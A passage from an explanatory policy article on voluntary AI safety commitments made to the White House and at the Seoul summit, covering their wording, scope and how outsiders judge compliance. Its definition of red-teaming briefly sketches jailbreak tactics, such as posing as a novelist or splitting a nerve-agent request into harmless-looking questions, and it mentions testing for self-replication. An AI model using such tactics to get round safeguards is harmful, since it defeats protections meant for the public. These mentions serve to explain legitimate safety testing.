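# Voluntary commitments by AI developers to governments and international safety forums: what they require and how compliance is judged

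## What voluntary commitments are and why governments asked for them

In AI policy, a voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes to a government or an international forum. It creates no legal duty by itself. Since July 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made several such commitments, mostly about testing models for dangerous abilities, publishing the results and protecting the models from theft. A company that has agreed to a set of commitments is called a signatory.

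Such a promise is easy to confuse with its neighbours. A law applies to every company within its reach, willing or not, and a regulator or a court stands behind it. A contract needs consent, as a pledge does, but each side gives something and can sue when the other fails to deliver. A company's own policy has no outside recipient at all, and the managers who wrote it can rewrite it next month. A voluntary commitment has an outside recipient and a public text, so a company cannot quietly amend it, yet the recipient gains no right to demand performance. The first set had been public for five days when lawyers labelled it "non-binding", in Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree To White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). (A broken pledge can still cause legal trouble by way of other laws.)

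Pledges and company policies overlap in one important case. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies promised governments that they would write and publish their own safety policies. The commitment requires each company to have a policy but leaves most of its content to the company.

### The vocabulary of the pledges

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In the summer of 2023 the standard example was OpenAI's GPT-4. The exact definition varies between documents. For the Seoul summit, frontier AI meant general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The White House text of July 2023 applied only to models "more powerful than" the best already released. A new model that only equals its best rival therefore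 meets the Seoul definition but is excluded from the White House one. Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, pointed out this exclusion within days in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an annotated copy of the announcement published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. A tester might ask for instructions for making a nerve agent, get a refusal, and then try again by posing as a novelist researching a thriller or by splitting the request into twenty harmless-looking chemistry questions. If one of these attempts works, the developer has a weakness to fix. Michael Depp, another of the CNAS researchers, pointed out that biosecurity and cybersecurity problems existed long before AI became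 part of them, so red teams need people who know those fields as well as AI.

A safety report is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, limits and safety tests. Companies call it a model card or system card. A reader might learn from one that the model handles forty languages, that it sometimes invents legal citations, and that red-teamers got it to write working malware in a few attempts out of a thousand.

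A safety framework is a standing, company-wide policy. It lists the severe risks the company tests for, sets thresholds (levels of risk or capability that the company will not pass without adequate safeguards) and specifies what the company does when a model reaches one. For example, a company might withhold any model that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen until safeguards reliably block that help. OpenAI adopted its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023, according to a company executive's statement in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government press release that announced the Seoul pledge.

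### The main pledges

The series began on 21 July 2023, when President Biden's administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to score all 16. In October 2023 the G7 governments issued the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers.

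In early November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Four major developers agreed there to open their systems to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The document that world leaders later acknowledged in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) was a chair's statement of a session's conclusions rather than a signed agreement.

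Sixteen organisations made commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and more had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a short text at the White House. News reports call it by different names. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

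| Date | Pledge | Who asked | How many agreed | Checker in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Biden administration | 7 at first, 15 by September 2023, 16 from July 2024 | None |
| October 2023 | G7 code of conduct | G7 governments | No signing round; the code addresses developers in general | None |
| November 2023 | Bletchley testing agreement | UK government | 4 developers, in Computer Weekly's account | The UK's AI Safety Institute was to test models; no one had the job of checking the companies |
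| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | UK and South Korean governments | 16 at first, more by February 2025 | None |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Trump administration | 6 | An external auditor, unnamed, for each company to hire |

One further American arrangement is missing from the table because its text is secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether companies are complying with it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that a White House meeting in early August 2026 between officials and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others produced a new voluntary framework, which the government kept private. On 9 September a coalition of advocates wrote to President Trump asking him to publish it. Their letter, on the website of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), objected to a confidential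 process that gives the federal government priority access to AI systems.

### Why governments asked for promises

The most obvious reason for seeking voluntary commitments in 2023 was speed. O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that the administration wanted something immediate while it worked on the slower process of getting laws through Congress. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as "an important bridge to government action".

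Voluntary commitments were also easier to secure because few organisations could build frontier AI systems. Fist observed in the CNAS commentary that the seven original signatories included most of those with the necessary expertise and supercomputers. Fist thought such commitments would be nearly impossible to secure for narrower AI tools, which far more developers can build.

Pledges can also cover companies in different countries more easily than statutes can. The Seoul signatories included Zhipu.ai from China, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates and Mistral from France, alongside the American companies, and no legislature has authority over all of them.

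Voluntary commitments also suited the state of the science. The full text of the July 2023 commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), describes safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", so a law requiring a particular test in 2023 would have risked locking in a bad one. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a voluntary scheme lets companies try different ways of meeting the same goal and aim at something other than minimising their legal risk. They also describe the drawbacks. Without penalties, a company may decline to join, join and do nothing, or do part of the work in a way that nobody can verify. Even a well-meaning company may struggle where success depends on others, because a pledge is less likely than a rule to reorganise a market or a supply chain. The announcement itself can also leave the public with the impression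 that something has changed.

By September 2026 the reasoning had shifted. Congress was at an impasse and Trump opposed federal legislation, according to Duball. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had overtaken the proposals of an earlier House task force and that there was still no consensus. Trump also argued that the companies should police themselves because outsiders would find it very hard to get into their models. The 2023 pledge was a stopgap until legislation arrived, whereas the 2026 accord looks more like a substitute for it. The signatories still left open the possibility of legislation, saying that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

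### Why companies agreed

Motives are harder to document than the text of the pledges, so most of what follows is inferred from executives' public statements and from how much the pledges burdened their companies.

Reputation is the motive companies state most freely. "Safety is how trust is earned", Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said at the 2026 signing, a line that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called the day's credo. Trump expects the same motive to enforce the accord. He told reporters it was "morally binding" and that if something went wrong "their companies are at stake", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Companies can earn this goodwill while changing little. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies already took some of the accord's steps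 in some form or had promised them before. The same was probably true of parts of the 2023 text, since a company that has spent tens of millions of dollars training a model has its own reasons to guard the model file.

Signing also gives a company some influence over the rules that follow. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that the company leaders had drafted the list of principles themselves, according to Scribner and colleagues. In 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, used the White House pledge as an occasion to back a licensing regime for highly capable models. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some experts and smaller competitors feared such rules would favour the rich incumbents who could afford to comply. At Seoul, Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

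The case that companies signed to head off regulation is weak for 2023 and stronger for 2026. The 2023 text opened with a call for new laws, and the signatories agreed to follow it only until regulations on the same issues came into force. In 2026, the president who asked for the signatures was also promising never to "stifle" the technology. But two of the six signatories that year, Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, described the accord as a start, and Amodei had been calling for a slowdown in AI development. The six probably had different reasons for signing.

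### The missing auditor

Critics raised the main objection on the day the first commitments were announced, in July 2023. O'Brien and Miller reported that day that some of the commitments involved third-party oversight, but the text left out who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that historically many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges.

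The administration had already responded to this criticism in the document, calling the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Paul Scharre of CNAS considered the step valuable, provided that binding regulation followed. Fist asked for a mechanism through which companies could prove that they had met each commitment, and this would not have to wait for Congress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul pledge a year later and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

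The reply has held up poorly in the United States. Biden issued an executive order with mandatory requirements, but Trump rescinded it, while nobody undid the voluntary commitments. Nor did anyone supply Fist's mechanism. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that the government had created no way to monitor whether companies did what they had promised. The 2026 accord is the first of the American pledges to include an auditor of the company's controls, and in December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

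### Four questions for judging compliance

With no official checker for most of these pledges, the judging has fallen to researchers, journalists and anyone else who cares to read the texts. They have to answer four questions, and it saves work to take them in order:

1. Does the commitment bind this company?
2. Does it cover this model?
3. What exactly did the company promise?
4. What evidence would show that the company did it?

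The first mostly depends on who signed and when. Microsoft signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments but not the 2026 accord, so it cannot breach the accord. Apple took on the 2023 commitments a year after the first group. Mergers complicate things a little. Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, but by December the White House was naming SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as the party to it.

The scope clause defines which models a commitment covers. In the 2023 text, it applies only to commitments that mention particular models. A promise to research societal risks doesn't mention any, so it still applies to a company in a year when it releases nothing.

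The wording of a commitment affects whether a company can be said to have broken it. In 2023 companies committed to "publish reports" for certain releases, but only to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments. The December 2026 deadlines differ in the same way. Companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December, but they only "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that hires its auditor late has therefore broken a commitment, while one whose committee reviews compliance late has only missed a target.

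Evidence is the hardest of the four, because most of the promises concern work inside the company. Fist warned in 2023 that a company could do something on paper without doing it well enough to reduce a risk, especially in security, where companies have good reason to keep the details private. Wang and colleagues note that only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, requires a company to disclose its work publicly. They gave a zero wherever they found no adequate public documentation, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it.

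## What the 2023 commitments to the White House require

The Biden White House published its voluntary commitments in two versions, and companies signed up in three rounds. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to the first version in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI agreed to the second, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), on 12 September 2023. Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported that Apple had "signed onto the voluntary commitments", which does not specify the version.

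Elon Musk's xAI is the obvious company missing from the signatories. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written after the 2024 election, noted that nobody had publicly identified xAI as a signatory and that it was unclear whether the White House had ever asked it to sign.

Both versions contain the same eight commitments in nearly the same words. They differ mainly in the scope clause, so what the commitments cover depends on which version a company signed.

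### The two scope clauses

Both the July and September versions limit the scope of commitments that "mention particular models". In the July version, these commitments cover only "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Examples of that frontier include GPT-4 (OpenAI), Claude 2 (Anthropic), PaLM 2 (Google), Titan (Amazon) and, for image generation, DALL-E 2. In the September version, the same commitments cover only generative models that surpass, overall, the signatory's own "current most advanced model".

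A July signatory therefore compares its new model with the best in the industry, while a September signatory compares it with its own previous best. The wording probably changed because Salesforce or Adobe might never release a model stronger than GPT-4, and the July wording would then have required nothing of them in any commitment that mentions models. Oddly, a September signatory far behind the leaders takes on duties each time it improves on its own best model, while OpenAI, which signed in July, can release a model that only matches a rival's and take on none.

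Neither version explains how to tell whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another, which is hard to judge when one is better at coding and the other at biology. The word "current" is a bigger problem in the July version. If it means the frontier of July 2023, the clause covers every model stronger than GPT-4, which now includes nearly every new flagship. If it means the frontier on the day of release, a company in second place could go years without releasing a covered model. The named examples support the first reading, but the word "frontier" supports the second. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each company on its flagship model, while accepting that the commitments might cover other models too.

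The September version also has some softer wording. It recognises that companies' responsibilities differ with their role in developing AI, and it makes some of the testing and information sharing subject to privacy law and existing contracts. This suits the second group, which included companies that mostly don't build their own models. Wang and colleagues would have gone further and written separate commitments for different kinds of company.

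### How firm the promises are

Some of the commitments are much more concrete than others, though Biden said at the launch, "These commitments are real, and they're concrete" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Each commitment has a short heading and a paragraph of explanation, and the firmest wording is often in the paragraph.

| Commitment | Operative words | Limited to models in scope? |
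|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | "commit … to developing" a testing regime | Yes |
| 2. Information sharing | "work toward" sharing; "commit to establish or join a forum" | No |
| 3. Protection of model weights | "will treat" unreleased weights as core intellectual property | Yes |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | "commit to establishing" rewards, or to include AI in an existing reward programme | Yes |
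| 5. Marking of AI-generated audio and images | "agree to develop" marking methods | Yes |
| 6. Public reporting | "commit to publish reports" | Yes |
| 7. Research on societal risks | "commit generally to" several aims | No |
| 8. AI for society's largest problems | "agree to support" research and education | No |

### Red-teaming and information sharing

Companies promise a red-teaming regime for "all major public releases of new models within scope", and they promise to draw on independent experts as well as their own staff. The regime has to give significant attention to five areas:

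- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- the discovery and exploitation of software flaws
- the effects of letting a model use tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

In the September version, a company only has to test the areas relevant to what its model can do and how people will use it. The commitment requires testing but lets each company decide how thoroughly to do it. It sets no minimum number of testers or hours, and it does not oblige a company to delay or withhold a model that does badly.

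The White House's fact sheet for the launch, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes testing of AI systems "before their release", but the red-teaming commitment itself sets no time for it. However, the reporting commitment covers adversarial tests that a company conducts "to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment", which would make little sense after deployment. A safety report that names the outside testers and describes tests in every listed area would be good evidence of compliance. Wang and colleagues applied a similar standard, giving credit for coverage only if a company's exercises had addressed all the risks listed in the commitment.

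The information-sharing commitment is much weaker. In its heading, companies commit only to "work toward" sharing information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, which a company could arguably do by holding a couple of exploratory meetings a year. In the fact sheet, companies simply commit to sharing. The only firm promise is to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. According to the text, the forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about risks, but companies aren't required to exchange any.

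All 16 companies belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a body set up by a federal agency. Wang and colleagues counted this as joining a forum but not as sharing information about risks, because it wasn't clear that members shared such information there. For sharing with governments, they looked for information that was not already public. Agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to a company's models qualified, but selling AI to government agencies and an executive's testimony to Congress did not.

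### Model weights and outside reports of flaws

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts until the model works. Anyone who steals the file that stores them can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and ignore the developer's rules, and the developer cannot switch off the copy.

The third commitment covers unreleased model weights. The company will treat them as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme for detecting insider threats and keep the weights in a secure environment. These requirements are specific and firmly worded. A company that deliberately publishes its weights doesn't break the commitment, since the aim is to prevent "unsanctioned release".

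Compliance is hard to prove because companies keep the details of their defences private. Wang and colleagues accepted fairly general statements as evidence. They gave Anthropic credit for indicating that it had an insider risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft credit for describing a secure research environment with access controls. Such statements are only claims that a control exists, and do not show that it works. A certificate from an independent assessor would be better evidence and would reveal less about a company's defences. Anthropic reports in the July 2026 update of its voluntary commitments page that independent assessors evaluate its cybersecurity and that it makes the resulting documents available.

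In the fourth commitment, companies promise to reward outsiders who find weaknesses in their AI systems, either by setting up bounties, contests or prizes or by adding the systems to an existing bug bounty programme. Software companies have long used bug bounties to pay people who report security flaws privately instead of exploiting them. The commitment covers "unsafe behaviors" as well as ordinary security holes, so a reliable way of getting a model to explain bomb-making should qualify.

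The bounty commitment is among the easiest of the eight to check, because companies must publicise a bounty to attract reports. Anthropic, for example, runs its programmes through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties, and also gives users an email address for reporting safety problems. The address alone wouldn't satisfy the commitment, which requires a reward. Wang and colleagues scored new bounties and the extension of existing ones as separate items, although the commitment allows a company to do either. They also cite research that found AI companies' policies discourage outside testers, some of whom fear legal action. The commitment doesn't require companies to promise not to sue them.

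### Marking AI-generated audio and images

Companies agree to develop robust ways for people to tell when audio or visual content is AI-generated. They can use a watermark, which is a signal embedded in the sound or picture itself, or provenance data, which is a record of the content's origin. They also promise to develop a tool for checking whether their own system made a particular piece of content. The watermark or provenance data should identify the service or model but need not identify the user.

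Exceptions considerably narrow the commitment to mark AI-generated content. It does not cover text, or content that people can readily recognise as artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. It applies only to systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking system. The commitment sets no deadline for developing that system, so a company that develops it slowly also postpones the marking.

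An outsider can test much of this by generating a picture and looking for the mark. Testing whether the mark is "robust" takes more work, because someone has to crop the picture, compress it or photograph the screen and see whether the mark survives. Wang and colleagues gave credit to companies that make no audio or images, because they have nothing to mark. This probably still applies to Anthropic. Its July 2026 page describes Claude's output as text and a text-to-speech voice, and the exception for assistants' default voices seems to cover the voice.

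### Public reporting

In the sixth commitment, the only one of the eight that promises a publication, companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". (The red-teaming commitment also has companies disclose their testing and safety procedures, but in these same reports.) Each report should include:

- the safety evaluations the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities
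- significant limits in performance that affect what the model is suitable for
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing that the company used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy

The heading adds the model's capabilities and the uses for which it is and is not appropriate.

The promise to publish reports is as firm as anything in the document. The wording on contents is softer, since the reports "should include" the listed items. Treating the list as optional would still be a stretch, because it would have no purpose if a blog post with a few benchmark scores were enough. The item on adversarial testing also requires results. Readers need to know how often the attacks worked and which ones succeeded, not just how many hours red-teamers spent attacking the model.

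The one exception is that companies have to report evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". This is sensible, because a report that printed a model's best answers about nerve agents would itself be dangerous. But the company decides what is responsible, and the text doesn't provide for anyone to review that decision. The exception also appears inside the item on safety evaluations, so on a natural reading it doesn't apply to the other three items. A company could withhold the questions and answers from a test on pathogens and still report that it ran the test, how it did so and what it concluded. Hiding the test's existence would be much harder to defend, because knowing about the test doesn't help anyone make a pathogen.

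The text sets no deadline for the report, so companies can dispute whether one is late. The commitment's stated purpose suggests that they should publish the report when they release the model. Companies acknowledge that "users should understand the known capabilities and limitations" of the systems they use, and people start using a model on the day it comes out. A report published two months later comes too late for those early users. But this deadline is only inferred from the purpose, and a company could reply that it promised a report and delivered one.

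The text also doesn't define a "significant" release, so a company can describe a model as a minor update and publish no report. The commitment covers only "public" releases, so it doesn't require a report on a model that a company keeps for its own staff, however capable the model is.

Because the reports are public, anyone can check that a company has published one. To judge the contents, Wang and colleagues split the commitment into seven yes-or-no questions, covering capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing. All 16 companies passed the question on capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, which is plausible because a list of what a model can do also advertises it.

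### Societal risks and society's largest problems

Under the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally to" empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. The commitment's heading also includes research on harmful bias and discrimination. It is hard to say what would count as a breach, but Wang and colleagues devised a workable test for the part about trust and safety teams. A company has to identify such a team and show that it has adequate resources or the authority to act. Google and Inflection passed, partly because their pre-launch process for models included trust and safety assessments.

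The commitments worked less well on child protection. Wang and colleagues credited Meta for its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there. They gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against it, because the text offered no basis for weighing the two. They ended up questioning, with good reason, whether commitments this general are meaningful at all.

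The eighth commitment is to support the development of frontier AI for problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. Companies also promise to support education and training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology. The commitment doesn't specify an amount of money or effort. Anthropic's $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation on health, education and economic mobility would clearly count, but so would something far smaller. Unlike most of the others, this commitment encourages companies to build and deploy more AI, which they were going to do anyway. The exception is helping citizens understand the technology, which has less commercial value. Wang and colleagues found no company with adequate evidence of having done this.

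### How long the commitments last

Both versions state, in the same words, that companies "intend" their promises to hold until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". "Intend" is weaker than "commit", so a company could probably leave by announcing that its intentions had changed. This would damage its reputation, but it would be hard to call the announcement itself a breach.

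The sentence doesn't specify whose regulations count. The first candidate was Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required leading developers to give the federal government their safety test results for powerful systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*. The administration evidently didn't think the order had ended the commitments, since it accepted Apple's signature nine months later and called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

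State law is a better candidate. In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, and other regulations. By Anthropic's description, the framework covers tests for several severe risks, the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents. This overlaps with the commitments on red-teaming and weights, but the description contains nothing about watermarks, bounties or research on bias. The most sensible reading is probably that a law on the security of weights would replace only the promise on weights, though the text doesn't settle this. The September 2026 accord can't have triggered the clause, because it is voluntary too.

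### Their standing since January 2025

No signatory appears to have publicly withdrawn from the 2023 commitments, and no official appears to have declared them over. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) started a review of policies stemming from the revoked order. The commitments aren't among those policies, because 15 of the 16 companies signed before Biden's order existed, and his White House said the order built on the commitments.

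Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told FedScoop after the 2024 election that Trump would not honour the commitments in full and that companies would face less federal pressure to act in the public interest. A president can't withdraw the commitments, because the companies made them, but can stop asking whether companies are keeping them. For commitments without an auditor, the practical effect may be similar to withdrawing them.

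FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they planned to stick to the commitments, and only three gave a clear yes. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about responsible AI or working with the government. Those statements didn't answer the question, but that doesn't mean the companies have withdrawn. The article contains no reply from the other seven.

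The nearest thing to a withdrawal came in early 2025, when Anthropic removed the commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed the change. Other Biden-era commitments, on sexual abuse imagery, stayed up, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. That made the removal look selective. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, as People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported. By 28 August 2025, Anthropic (2025) again listed the 2023 commitments among the pledges on its site.

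## What companies promised at international summits

Nine of the companies that signed the White House commitments repeated all eight promises, in shorter form, at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. They and seven other organisations also each made a new promise to decide in advance which risks from their models would be intolerable, publish that decision, and abandon a model if they couldn't reduce those risks.

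The Seoul text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, opens with a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit. A paragraph of "current best practices" then lists the eight promises carried over from Washington. The rest is eight commitments, numbered I to VIII, under three outcomes: companies manage the risks of their models, are accountable for doing so, and are appropriately transparent with outsiders. A promise's place in the document matters because the main exception covers only some of the numbered commitments.

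### Who signed, and by when

The seven organisations new to this kind of pledge were xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, China's Zhipu.ai, and two from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. The UK government added more names on 7 February 2025, which MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified as Nvidia, Magic AI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a research non-profit that tests frontier models, also counts sixteen companies at first and four later, for a total of twenty.

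DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, are not among the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Neither are Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, although all six signed the 2023 White House commitments. xAI signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, so anyone who wants to hold it to promises on red-teaming or public reporting has to cite the Seoul text.

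The same summit produced a second company document, the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), which is easy to confuse with the first. In the pledge, dated 22 May, technology companies acknowledge their role in "fostering the AI industry ecosystem" and creating new value. Signing the pledge did not make a company a signatory to the safety commitments.

The safety frameworks were due "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which met in Paris in February 2025. The original sixteen companies had almost nine months. The four that joined later signed the week before the summit. The text sets no separate deadline for them, so read literally, it required their frameworks within a few days, and it would be harsh to call a company late on that basis. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025.

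By the time the frameworks were due, governments had largely turned to other subjects. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counted fifteen references to AI safety in the declaration that states endorsed at Bletchley, fourteen at Seoul and six at Paris. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom, which had co-hosted Seoul, endorsed the Paris statement. The Seoul text didn't assign anyone to collect the frameworks, so a company that missed the deadline had no official to answer to.

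### The eight numbered commitments

Commitments I to V come under the outcome on managing risk, VI under accountability, and VII and VIII under transparency.

| No. | What the company promises | Where the wording is loose | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Companies "should" consider outside evaluations, again "as appropriate" | A dated risk assessment for the model |
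| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check how close a model is to them | Outside input, explanations and examples are all things that "should" happen | Thresholds specific enough to test |
| III | Describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds | No minimum standard for a safeguard | A safeguard matched to each threshold |
| IV | Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold, up to abandoning the model | The company itself assesses the remaining risk | A written procedure and signs that the company followed it |
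| V | Keep investing in the ability to do I to IV | No amount of money or effort | Revised frameworks, new research |
| VI | Adhere to I to V, and assign roles and resources for it | The company designs its own governance | Named roles with stated powers |
| VII | Be publicly transparent about I to VI | An exception for risk and commercial secrets | Published detail, or a stated reason for withholding it |
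| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it | "if at all" | An explanation, even if the answer is that nobody does |

The numbered Seoul commitments apply earlier in a model's life than anything in the White House text. The 2023 White House promises on red-teaming and reporting apply to public releases. At Seoul, companies agreed to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", and commitment IV covers a model's development as well as its deployment. The commitments therefore still apply if a company keeps a dangerous model for its own staff.

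Every reference to models in the commitments means frontier models only. On a strict reading, this excludes a model slightly behind the leaders, and several signatories may never have built a model that qualifies. Those companies still seem obliged to publish at least a short safety framework explaining when its rules would start to apply. They could argue that the framework would have nothing to govern, but the opening promise to publish one applies to all "the above organisations", whatever they have built, and each company knew what models it had when it signed.

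The numbered commitments are weak on outside testing. Commitment I only suggests that companies consider evaluations by independent testers and governments, so a company that never commissioned one could still claim to have kept it. The list of best practices is firmer. It includes "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats, which makes it a better basis for a complaint that a company refused all outside testers. Commitment VIII would only require the company to disclose that it had none.

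### Thresholds and the promise to stop

In the Seoul text, a threshold is the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Each company sets its own thresholds and can define them by what a model can do, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. A note adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

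Outsiders can use this condition to tell a real threshold from a vague one. "The model poses an unacceptable biological risk" fails because two experts could look at the same evidence and still disagree. "The model gives a person without laboratory training enough help to produce a listed pathogen" more or less passes because a trial could test it. Under Commitment II, companies should also give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk and explain how they chose their thresholds. Readers can easily check a published framework for both.

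It is much harder to judge whether a company has set its threshold at the right level. A company could write a testable threshold that no model will reach for a decade. The text restrains this in two ways. Companies should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, and their thresholds should align with international agreements. The second restraint had little content in 2024. Governments at Seoul issued a parallel statement, which Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* described as lacking specificity. The statement listed factors that criteria for assessing risk "may include", such as a model's capabilities, safeguards and foreseeable misuse.

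Beth Barnes, METR's founder, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's press release as an agreement by companies to set out "red lines". Each company sets its own thresholds, however. Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, said in the same release that thresholds need to be interoperable. The commitments don't require this, so the same model could exceed one company's threshold and fall well below another's.

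Commitment IV contains the strongest promise in the document. Companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. The White House text has no equivalent. Bengio praised this promise specifically.

It is also very hard to show that a company has broken commitment IV. Suppose tests show that a new model helps novices work with a pathogen, which puts it over the company's threshold. The company adds filters that block biology questions, concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable and releases the model. An independent biologist might consider the filters ineffective, but the company has still arguably kept the commitment, which allows it to proceed if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, where "they" means the company itself. A clear breach would need something like an internal document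 showing that the company concluded the risk was still too high and released the model anyway.

Breaches of the rest of commitment IV are easier to see. A company has to set out "explicit processes" for a model that reaches a threshold, so a framework falls short if it lists thresholds but not the steps the company will take when a model reaches one. A safety report can also reveal a breach if it shows that a model reached a threshold and that the company hadn't put the promised safeguards in place by the release date.

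### Accountability, and the exception for secrets

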